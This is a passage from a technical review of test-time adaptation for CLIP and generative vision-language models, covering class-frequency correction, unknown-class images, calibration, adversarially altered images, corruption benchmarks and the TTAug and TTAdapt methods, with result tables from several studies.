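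$$q_{ic} = \frac{p_{ic}\,\pi_c}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,\pi_k} \qquad \pi_c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} q_{ic}$$

Suppose CLIP gives one picture a probability of 50% for "stork", 45% for "heron" and 5% for "deer". If the estimated frequencies in the batch are 20%, 70% and 10%, the corrected probabilities are 24% for "stork", 75% for "heron" and 1% for "deer". The clear pictures of herons thus help classify the unclear one. MOON estimates how likely each class is for individual images as well as for the batch.

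Correcting predictions with class frequencies estimated from a batch makes the user wait for the batch to fill, and each answer then depends on the other images in it. The correction can also mislabel rare animals. Suppose the model assigns the only deer in a batch 60% for "deer", 30% for "heron" and 10% for "stork", and the estimated frequencies are 3%, 95% and 2%. The correction changes the answer to "heron" with 93% confidence. This mistake is especially harmful if the camera is there to find rare animals.

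The benefit also depends on the stream, since a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes contains little information about class frequencies. To check whether images of the same class arrive in runs, one can count how often consecutive images get the same predicted class, then shuffle the predictions and count again. A much higher count before shuffling means that they do. The predictions should come from plain CLIP, because if only the adapted model keeps predicting "heron", the likelier explanation is collapse.

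### Images of classes outside the list

An image whose class is not on the list has no correct answer, but an adaptation method may still learn from it. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by mixing such images into streams of images from listed classes. Each method rejected images whose confidence fell below a threshold and adapted only to the rest. The threshold was set to split recent confidence scores into two groups with as little variation as possible within each.

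The table gives percentages averaged over four sources of unknown images, including house numbers and textures, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. A known image counts as correct only if the method accepts it and predicts the right class. The harmonic mean of the two rates is low if either rate is low, so 90% and 10% give 18%. The SoTTA method updates the model only on the stored images the model is most confident about.

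| Method | Known images correct | Unknown images rejected | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean if it learned only from known images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 82.6 | 91.1 | 86.5 | no updates |
| Tent | 88.7 | 70.2 | 77.8 | 89.3 |
| SoTTA | 89.7 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.7 |
| TPT | 80.9 | 91.5 | 85.7 | 88.2 |

Tent classified more of the known images correctly than plain CLIP but accepted over three times as many unknown ones. On house numbers, its rejection rate fell from 98.4% to 52.9%. The last column shows that learning from the unknown images caused the harm, because all three methods beat plain CLIP when they learned only from known images. That comparison needs labels, so a deployed system can't reproduce it.

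Cao and colleagues found that unknown images often produced gradients about ten times as large as those from known images. This is consistent with the entropy loss, whose gradient is close to zero when a prediction is nearly certain. A few unknown images that pass the filter can therefore outweigh many known ones. Each update also raises the model's confidence in unknown images, so more of them pass the filter later.

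AdaND keeps CLIP frozen and trains a separate detector for unknown images, using plain CLIP's accept-or-reject decisions as pseudo-labels. If a stream contains no unknown images, such a detector tends to reject known ones, so AdaND also feeds it Gaussian noise as artificial unknown images. Its reported harmonic mean on ImageNet is 8.3 points above that of existing adaptation methods. But because the classifier is frozen, it does not become more accurate on known images that are noisy or blurred.

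In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) studied corrupted images, half of them from unknown classes. Instead of CLIP, they used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the unknown images were corrupted house numbers.

The table gives the results in percent. The separation score is the probability that a random known image gets higher confidence than a random unknown one, so 50% is chance level. For the last two columns, the method rejects images whose entropy is above a threshold, chosen to give the best average of the two rates. UniEnt+ lowers entropy on images it classifies as known and raises it on images it classifies as unknown.

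| Method | Known images correct, no rejection | Separation score | Known images correct, with rejection | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 66.1 | 78.5 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5 | 87.4 | 64.9 | 90.1 |

Without adaptation, the classifier got 81.7% of the known images right and scored 77.9% on separating known from unknown images. SoTTA improved accuracy on known images the most but became the worst at telling them from unknown ones, so ranking these methods by ordinary accuracy would put the least suitable one first. UniEnt+ rejected nine in ten unknown images, but its accuracy on known images fell by about 20 points because the classifier was uncertain about many of those too.

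Li and Shelhamer also replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so the model can give every class a low probability. With this change, Tent's separation score rose from 70.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy on known images barely changed. The new sigmoid outputs required fine-tuning the final layer on labelled training images. CLIP has no trained final layer of this kind, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

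A sign that adaptation is failing is that the model's confidence rises most on images where plain CLIP has low confidence. Looking at a sample of those images helps. If many show the same subject and it isn't on the class list, such as empty grass or a passing car, adding it to the list may solve the problem. Otherwise, plain CLIP can be used to reject images and the adapted model to classify the rest, though this combination needs its own test.

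### Correct predictions that become wrong

Average accuracy can rise even when adaptation turns many right predictions wrong. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues compared TPT's predictions with plain CLIP's image by image. On ImageNet and EuroSAT, more than 90% of adaptations either didn't change whether the answer was right or turned a right answer into a wrong one. TPT raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points, which would happen if, for example, it corrected the predictions for 4% of images and spoiled those for 1.8%.

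They propose skipping adaptation when the views of an image already agree with the original. Their score, called CAS, uses the kept views *S* and compares each view's class probabilities **p**ᵢ with those of the original image, **p**₀:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_0] \qquad w_i = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_0)}{\sum_{j \in S}\cos(\mathbf{p}_j, \mathbf{p}_0)}$$

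Here *ŷᵢ* is the class predicted for view *i*, and *ŷ*₀ is the class predicted for the original image. Suppose three of six views predict the same class as the original, with cosines of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the other three have cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The score is 2.6/4.0 = 0.65. Images with high scores keep plain CLIP's answer, and the others go through adaptation.

The table shows results on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16 when the rule skipped 85% of adaptations. The STS method adapts only a small number of parameters.

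| Method | Accuracy, all adapted (%) | Accuracy, 85% skipped (%) | Hours, all adapted | Hours, 85% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 68.88 | 69.03 | 7.76 | 2.55 |
| R-TPT | 69.36 | 69.43 | 6.73 | 2.40 |
| STS | 68.83 | 69.20 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| ZERO | 69.28 | 69.32 | 5.42 | 4.96 |

Skipping adaptation did not reduce accuracy, and it made TPT about three times as fast. The small accuracy gains, between 0.04 and 0.37 points, are weaker evidence that the rule prevents harm. The rule saves much less time for ZERO, which has no gradient step to skip. Computing the score also requires predictions for the views, and plain CLIP already takes 1.65 hours to process 64 views of every image.

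CAS is good at finding images whose predictions adaptation won't change, but it doesn't separate helpful changes from harmful ones well. Both kinds of change tend to occur when the views disagree with the original, so the images in both cases get low scores and go through adaptation. The similarity weights don't help much. They add up to one, so any image whose kept views all agree with the original scores exactly 1, however different the probabilities are. Counting the views that agree worked almost as well in the researchers' tests.

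This limitation shows on Pets, where TPT brings no gain in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, so skipping it on random images should not reduce accuracy. Jiang and colleagues averaged accuracy over different skipping rates, with more weight on the lower ones, and got 87.6% for random skipping and 87.3% for CAS. CAS is therefore a good way to save computing time once a labelled sample has shown that adaptation helps. If adaptation doesn't help, it is better to turn it off.

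### Methods that don't suit the images or the model

Some methods fail without a long build-up of errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, plain CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 25.51%. R-TPT, a variant of TPT designed to resist deliberately altered images, scored 4.54%, and BCA, which accumulates statistics about each class, scored 3.93%. Both were more accurate than plain CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

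Huang and colleagues don't explain either result, and no experiment isolates the cause. R-TPT's result may come from the test setup. They list deliberately altered inputs among its evaluation settings, which would lower accuracy if the corruption test also used them. R-TPT's other results are inconsistent as well. On ImageNet-A, it gained 5 points over plain CLIP with ViT-B/16 but lost 11 with ViT-B/32 and 12 with ResNet-101. Sheng and colleagues found a gain of 6 points with ResNet-50.

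BCA's failure seems more likely to come from the method itself. It scored 0.12% on Gaussian noise, which is about chance level for 1,000 classes, and 23.0% on brightness changes, where plain CLIP scored 55.6%. It also lost 10 points on ImageNet-Sketch. BCA learns class frequencies and class averages from its own predictions, so if it often predicts certain classes wrongly, it could start predicting them even more often. Bad views can't fully explain the failure, because ZERO votes over similar views and still scored 52.9% on brightness changes.

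Whether adaptation helps depends on the model as well as the images. BATCLIP improves ViT-B/16's accuracy on corrupted images, but with ResNet-50 it reduced accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet from 58.2% to 36.4% and on Food101 from 75.4% to 5.6%. Sheng and colleagues also tested TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist deliberately altered images. DPE, which gradually adjusts class embeddings for both text and images, halved TeCoA's average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets, from 36.2% to 18.2%. Only one of the methods that adapt to one image at a time raised TeCoA's average, by 0.3 points.

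Failures this large are easy to find with a trial run on labelled reference images, if the trial uses the exact encoder and weights planned for deployment and the images include the damage expected there. A trial on clean photographs would have missed BCA's failure. The trial should also be long enough for errors to build up. It can't cover unexpected kinds of damage, so the comparison with plain CLIP should continue afterwards, and the system should switch back to plain CLIP automatically if disagreement suddenly rises.

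### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Adaptation can raise accuracy while making the model's confidence less useful. Sheng and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for CLIP ResNet-50. They also removed half of the class names from each fine-grained dataset and tested whether confidence distinguished images of the remaining classes from images of the removed ones.

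The table gives their results in percent. The calibration errors for natural shifts are averages of the individual scores on the four shifted sets, excluding ImageNet. C-TPT is a version of TPT designed to preserve calibration, and RLCF adapts the prompt using scores from a second CLIP model.

| Method | Accuracy, natural shifts | Calibration error, natural shifts | Calibration error, fine-grained | Separation of known and unknown classes |
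|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 40.7 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 66.2 |
| C-TPT | 42.7 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 |
| TPT | 43.8 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 64.6 |
| MTA | 43.9 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 63.5 |
| RLCF | 44.2 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 62.1 |
| TPS | 43.8 | 38.5 | 21.2 | 65.1 |
| TDA | 42.2 | 12.8 | 9.2 | not tested |
| ECALP | 42.5 | 56.4 | 32.2 | not tested |

TPT gained 3 points of accuracy under natural shifts, but its calibration error rose by more than 10 points. ECALP's calibration error was far higher, at 75.8 on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was 22.3%. If that error consists entirely of overconfidence, ECALP's average confidence was about 98%, and a 90% confidence threshold would accept nearly all of its mistakes.

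The ability to separate unknown classes from known ones fell less, by 0.6 to 4.1 points, but it was already poor. On Aircraft, plain CLIP scored 31%, well below chance, so aircraft missing from the list usually got higher confidence than those on it. Going back to plain CLIP avoids the extra loss, but its confidence still doesn't reliably detect unknown classes.

Overconfidence is sometimes visible without labels. Suppose adaptation changes 5% of CLIP's predictions and raises its average confidence from 60% to 85%. Accuracy can't have risen by more than 5 points, so at least 20 of the 25 points of extra confidence are unjustified.

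Temperature scaling can correct the adapted model's overall confidence level, but it can't help with ZERO, whose vote returns a class without a usable confidence. C-TPT keeps calibration closer to plain CLIP's, but its accuracy gain is less dependable. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, C-TPT averaged 55.6% on the natural-shift sets, below plain CLIP's 57.2%.

### Deliberately altered images

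An attacker can change an image too slightly for people to notice and still make CLIP misclassify it. Sheng and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, which reduced CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy on the fine-grained datasets to 1.8%. TPT reached 1.9%, while ZERO and R-TPT, which combine predictions from several views, reached 37.7% and 37.6%. Plain CLIP scores about 64% on unaltered images, so these two methods recover a little over half of the loss. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposes a different defence. It adds a little random noise to an image, and if the embedding moves suspiciously little, it changes the image further to push the embedding away from where the attacker put it. These defences would probably do worse against an attacker who knows about them. Sheng and colleagues designed their attacks against plain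 CLIP, and Xing and colleagues note that attackers have got around earlier test-time defences by designing attacks specifically for them. If an online method stores altered images, it can also become less accurate on unaltered ones. When Sheng and colleagues mixed altered images into a stream of EuroSAT images, TDA's accuracy on the unaltered images fell from 33.3% to 23.1%, almost exactly plain CLIP's level.

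## Models that answer questions about images

CLIP can only choose among the class names it receives. Many newer vision-language models generate text instead, so they can describe a photograph or answer a question about it without a list of classes. However, their errors are harder to trace and count than CLIP's.

Most such models connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder produces a vector for each part of the image, and a small connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives them together with the question and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image *I*, a question *q* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the probability of the whole answer is

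$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. A model that has generated "The deer is" will probably describe a deer, even if the animal in the image is a dog.

### Seeing, reasoning and guessing

Suppose someone shows a model a dark photograph of green bananas and asks what colour they are. The image encoder may fail to capture the colour, and the language model may then answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. If the person instead asks how many bananas there are, the encoder may capture all of them, but the language model may still miscount.

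*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how well a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions when the images are removed. On MMBench, which tests general image understanding, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of questions correctly with the images and 43.0% without them. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder, specialist questions with ten options, it scored 40.7% with the images and 23.7% without.

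They call this difference the visual gain and use it to scale the loss from a corruption:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

If a model scores 90% on clean images, 70% on corrupted ones and 45% with no image, the corruption has removed 20 of the 45 points that the images contributed, or 44%. A loss above 100% means the model does worse with the corrupted image than with none. Qwen3-VL-4B exceeded 100% on MMMU-Pro under two corruptions, but only by one or two of the 532 questions, which could easily be chance.

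Another approach is to sort the wrong answers by type. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used GPT-4o to do this for two models, SmolVLM2-500M and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VQAv2, a set of open questions about photographs, the most common error for both models was a wrong detail about a correctly identified object. Among errors in the three main categories, plausible guesses unrelated to the image made up 20% for the larger model and 4% for the smaller one. However, GPT-4o received only the text of the questions and answers, so it couldn't check the images.

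A more direct test is to replace the image with an accurate description written by a person. If the model then answers correctly, the original error probably came from processing the image. If it still fails, the language model is the more likely cause.

### Scoring free text

A correct generated answer can be worded in many ways, so measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested models on nine datasets with six scoring rules.

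| Rule | Datasets | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | GQA, OCRVQA | Text identical to the reference |
| Agreement with people | TextVQA | Full credit for matching at least three people's answers |
| Numerical tolerance | ChartQA | A number within 5% of the reference |
| Containment | OCRBench | The reference appears anywhere in the answer |
| Option chosen | AI2D, MME-RealWorld, AMBER | The right letter, or the right "yes" or "no" |
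| Word overlap | COCO Captions | Partial credit for shared words in the same order |

Exact-match scoring can mark correct answers as wrong. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored 0.0% on 1,000 GQA questions but 73.2% on TextVQA. The model is very unlikely to have misunderstood every GQA image. It more likely gave answers such as "It is a dog." where the reference was "dog". Because accuracy can't fall below zero, this score would also make the model look perfectly robust to any corruption.

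Containment has the opposite problem, since "This isn't a dog" contains "dog". Word overlap can rank a wrong caption above a right one. ROUGE-L, the measure for COCO Captions, finds the longest sequence of words that two captions share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "a dog runs on the beach", the caption "a dog runs on the road" scores 83%, while "a brown dog is running along a sandy beach" scores 40%.

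*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) measures loss as the drop from the mildest of five severities to the worst, as a percentage of the score at the mildest. This formula leaves out any accuracy lost between the undamaged image and the mildest severity, a loss that was already noticeable for CLIP.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems but make guessing easier. They are therefore most informative alongside a test without images.

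### Losses under artificial corruption

Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of alteration to 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions. They applied 42 of the alterations at three severities and the other seven, such as flipping the image, at a single setting, making 133 tests per model. Their main comparison covers nine open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and no closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

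The average loss on MMBench was small, between about 1.7 and 3.5 points depending on the model, but a few alterations lowered accuracy far more. The table shows the drop in MMBench accuracy, in points, at the highest severity. The Gemma column is for one model, and each of the other columns is an average over a model family.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
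| Upsampling | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point, even at its strongest. Fog was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models at any severity. Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling and distortion do more harm because they disturb the small patches that the image encoder divides a picture into, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

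Corruption severity was a poor predictor of accuracy loss. Mild glass blur, which scatters neighbouring pixels, lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than most other corruptions did at full strength. For most of the models, glass blur also lowered accuracy more at its mildest setting than at its strongest. This is the reverse of what one would expect, so the severity settings for this corruption need checking. However, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that earlier studies also found only a weak relationship between severity and accuracy.

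Turning images upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1. These losses may overstate the models' weakness because the questions and reference answers stayed the same. If a question asks what colour a car is, inverting the colours can make the reference answer wrong. Turning the image upside down can do the same for questions about what is above or to the left of something.

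Extra reasoning didn't make up for lost visual information. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 50.0% and the ordinary version 35.2%. Under the strongest upsampling, that lead nearly disappeared, with scores of 26.9% and 26.3%. Averaged over all 133 alterations, the thinking version lost 3.8 points but kept most of its lead, so it is still the better choice for mildly damaged images.

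### Difficult lighting, viewpoints and materials

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models under conditions that a robot might meet, such as darkness, glare, transparent objects, unusual camera angles and clutter. Its examples, about 7,200 in total, come from existing datasets, new photographs and edited images. Some are multiple-choice questions, while others require the model to point to an object or draw a box around it.

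For some scenes, the models answered the same question about the original image and an edited version with more difficult conditions. The table gives average accuracy by model family, in percent.

| Family | Original image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

The newest Qwen family's accuracy fell the most but was still the highest on the edited images. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost almost no accuracy, but they got so few questions right on the original images that their small drop isn't evidence of robustness.

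On the full benchmark, which contains only difficult scenes, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the highest accuracy of the 16 models, at 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%. Without scores on matching easy scenes, these figures don't measure how much accuracy the closed models lost. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning and may have lowered some models' scores. Part of the grounding score counts a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. Many useful answers would fail that standard even on a clear photograph.

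In scenes that were dark throughout, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8%, Gemini 3.1 44.3% and Qwen3.5-27B 60.1%. No model exceeded 28.3% on stacked objects. The mix of questions may differ between conditions, so it isn't clear that stacking itself lowers scores more than darkness does.

Neither benchmark tests a change from one medical scanner or satellite sensor to another. To measure the accuracy loss from such a change, users need labelled samples from both the old and the new source, with the same questions for each.

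### Compressed models

To run a model on a phone or robot, developers often use a small one or store its parameters less precisely. Erol compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stored with 4 bits per parameter, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about one fifteenth as many parameters but stores each with 16 bits. The only visual corruption was moderate Gaussian blur, applied to 100 images that both models had handled correctly.

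The study found no difference in robustness to blur, as both models' accuracy fell from 100% to 97%. The 95% interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so a sample of 100 could easily have missed a moderate difference. Erol also selected only images that both models got right, which may have left out the ones that blur affects most.

The two models differ in size, precision and design, so comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of compression. Erol therefore ran two more models on the same images.

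| Model | Bits per parameter | Clean (%) | Blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100 | 97 |

The last two rows are not evidence that compressing the model to 4-bit storage makes it more sensitive to blur, although Erol reads them that way. Both versions got 97% of the blurred images right. The 4-bit version started at 100% because Erol had chosen images it got right, so its accuracy could only fall, while the 16-bit version could gain on some images and lose on others.

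The models differed more on undamaged images. Erol showed them images containing an object and asked whether it was true that the object was *not* shown. SmolVLM2-500M wrongly said yes in all 100 COCO trials, and the 4-bit Qwen model did so in 14. The gap could reflect weaker language skills rather than weaker vision.

Confidence was a further problem. Erol calculated it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens:

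$$\text{confidence} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T}$$

On 2,000 VQAv2 questions, the 4-bit Qwen model's confidence averaged 0.999 and was above 0.9 for every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were correct. A confidence threshold would be almost useless for detecting its errors. SmolVLM2-500M's confidence varied more but was too high on VQAv2 and too low on captions, so one threshold wouldn't suit both tasks.

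### TTAug: averaging while the answer is being written

Kaya and colleagues adapted the idea of combining several views to models that generate text. Their method, test-time augmentation (TTAug), changes no parameters:

1. Make 16 altered versions of the input, with changes to both the image and the wording of the question.
2. For each version, compute the probability of every possible next token.
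3. Average these probabilities over the versions.
4. Add the token with the highest average to the answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with every version continuing from the same partial answer.

Suppose a model sees three versions of a picture and gives "deer" probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.55, and "dog" 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35. The averages are 0.53 for "deer" and 0.38 for "dog", so the model adds "deer" to the answer. It then predicts the token after "deer" for all three versions, including the one for which "dog" was more probable.

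Voting on complete answers is a common alternative, but it doesn't work well for captions because two correct captions are rarely identical. Kaya and colleagues also argue that combining tokens corrects mistakes before they spread. Let *p_t* be the model's chance of getting token *t* right if everything before it is right, and *q_t* the same chance after combining versions. A single ordinary answer is then fully correct with probability *A*, the product of all the *p_t*. If the alternative is to generate *N* separate answers and use a selector that recognises a correct one with probability *s*, the chances of a fully correct result are

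$$P_{\text{combining}} = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T \qquad P_{\text{choosing}} = s - s\,(1 - A)^N$$

If combining versions always raises a token's probability of being correct, from *p_t* to *q_t*, by at least a fixed percentage, then combining tokens succeeds more often than choosing among whole answers once the answers are long enough. With *p_t* = 0.95, *q_t* = 0.97, eight answers and a perfect selector, choosing among whole answers succeeds 47% of the time for 50-token answers, compared with 22% for combining tokens. For 200-token answers, combining tokens succeeds more often, at 0.2% compared with 0.03%. The proof therefore has little bearing on one-word answers, and it assumes that combining versions improves every token.

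### What TTAug and TTAdapt gain

Test-time adaptation (TTAdapt), from the same paper, trains the model on TTAug's answer as a pseudo-label. It updates all the parameters, generates a new combined answer with the updated model, and trains again. The third round produces the final answer, and TTAdapt resets the model before the next question.

The table gives results for SmolVLM2-2.2B, in percent. The six-dataset averages are calculated from the individual scores and exclude the three datasets whose scores depend most on wording.

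| Dataset | Plain model | Only the image altered | Only the question altered | TTAug | TTAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.2 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| TextVQA | 73.2 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D | 68.5 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 27.8 | 26.6 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER | 68.7 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
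| Average of these six | 64.2 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| OCRVQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| COCO Captions | 9.1 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Average of all nine | 43.8 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

Across all nine datasets, TTAug gains 4.5 points and TTAdapt gains 6.5. Without OCRVQA, GQA and COCO Captions, TTAug gains 2.4 points and TTAdapt gains 0.7. Much of the reported gain, and all of TTAdapt's lead over TTAug, therefore comes from those three datasets, where changing the form of the answer can raise the score.

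Almost all of TTAug's improvement came from rewording the question, and altering only the image brought no average gain, so there is little reason to expect TTAug to help with fog or noise. None of the nine datasets pairs clean images with damaged versions, so neither method has yet been shown to recover accuracy lost to distribution shift.

Kaya and colleagues chose TTAug's settings using SmolVLM2-2.2B, and gains on other models were mostly smaller. Ovis2-2B's average over nine datasets rose from 65.2% to 67.2%, but the whole increase came from a 24-point gain on GQA. The average over the other eight datasets fell by 0.7 points.

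TTAug took 4.77 seconds per question instead of 1.43 and used 8.75 GB of memory instead of 4.60 when it processed all 16 versions in parallel. Processing them one after another uses less memory but takes longer. TTAdapt must need much more computation, because it runs TTAug several times and trains the whole model for every question. Training also requires memory for gradients and the optimizer.

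### Repairing or cropping the image before answering

StressDART, a method from Wu and colleagues, tries to identify and correct what makes an image difficult. Qwen3-VL-4B identifies the problem, then Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, produces a corrected image, for example by brightening a dark scene or cropping to a small object. Qwen3-VL-4B then answers the question using both the original and the corrected image.

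Accuracy on RoboStressBench rose from 43.2% to 49.0%, or to 48.9% with the corrected image alone. This is direct evidence that changing the image can help under difficult conditions, but Wu and colleagues tested it with only one answering model. The result also combines cropping with other corrections, so it doesn't show how much cropping alone would help. Some of the benchmark's difficult images were made by editing, and these may be easier to repair than photographs taken in real darkness.

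Using a larger model was about as effective as correcting the images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.7% on the original, uncorrected images, and Qwen3-VL-30B scored 55.9%. An editing model can also add an object that wasn't there, as a diffusion model can when it cleans images for CLIP, so it is sensible to keep the original image as a second input.

### Which findings from CLIP carry over

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that some image encoders made models more resistant to common corruptions than others, in both captioning and question answering. Larger models also tend to be more accurate on difficult images, as with CLIP, but InternVL3.5-14B scored lower on RoboStressBench than the 4-billion-parameter version.

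Here too, lowering the entropy of averaged predictions adds little beyond the averaging. Kaya and colleagues adjusted the weight of each altered version to lower the entropy of the averaged next-token probabilities. The mean score over all nine datasets was 48.3%, the same as with equal weights.

Favouring confident predictions did not help here, although it brought most of the gain from using multiple views in CLIP. With eight versions per question, giving more weight to low-entropy predictions scored 47.6%, compared with 47.9% for equal weights. This may be because CLIP's random crops often miss the object, so there are more bad views to filter out.

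None of these studies tested methods that store earlier images, such as TDA, or methods that adjust normalization layers, such as Tent, SAR and Mint, on models that generate text. TDA stores images by class name, so it would need a substitute for its class list. Tent could have trouble with a model like the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because nearly certain predictions provide almost no gradient. A low-entropy answer may also come from the language model's priors and depend little on the image, so making the model more confident could reinforce a guess such as that bananas are yellow.

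## Comparing the methods and choosing one

Papers usually compare adaptation methods with plain CLIP and a single prompt template, but users can usually do better than that baseline without adaptation. A newer or larger encoder often improves accuracy more than any of these methods, and better prompts improve it somewhat with almost no extra compute. Neither change introduces a risk that accuracy will collapse partway through a stream.

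### Better models and better prompts

SigLIP ViT-B/16 has the same nominal size as CLIP ViT-B/16. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, it averages 67.34% on the four natural-shift sets without adaptation. The best adapted CLIP ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues uses TPS and reaches 63.01%. On the fine-grained datasets, SigLIP averages 73.89%, compared with 69.39% for CLIP with OnZeta.

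SigLIP isn't better on every kind of image, though. It scores 45.1% on ImageNet-A, where TPS brings CLIP to 58.4%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, it scores 41.3%, about the same as plain CLIP, while ECALP brings CLIP to about 55%.

*A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models* (Döbler, Marsden et al., 2024) tested prompts, a larger encoder and adaptation in one study. The averages below, in percent, are calculated from the paper's error rates on each dataset, except for the SigLIP row, which repeats the figures above. VTE and ROID are adaptation methods.

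| Model and method | Templates | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | One | 57.2 | 63.5 | 24.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Several | 59.5 | 64.8 | 26.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with TPT | One | 60.7 | 64.7 | 24.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with VTE | Several | 64.6 | 65.1 | 25.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with ROID | Several | 60.1 | 66.7 | 34.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | One | 70.0 | 70.8 | 39.5 |
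| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Several | 72.0 | 72.4 | 41.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | One | 67.3 | 73.9 | not tested |

CLIP ViT-L/14 with one template beats every version of CLIP ViT-B/16 in all three columns. It has 428 million parameters, compared with 150 million for ViT-B/16, and needs about four times as much computation. TPT on the smaller model needs far more computation than that, because it runs 64 views through the image encoder, runs the prompts through the text encoder twice and computes a gradient. A user who has enough compute to run TPT on the smaller model can therefore usually run the larger one.

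Extra templates add almost no computation at inference time, because the text embeddings can be computed once in advance. They raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.5% to 41.4%, and the average gain was similar elsewhere. However, accuracy fell on some datasets, including a drop of 1.6 points for ViT-B/16 on Flowers.

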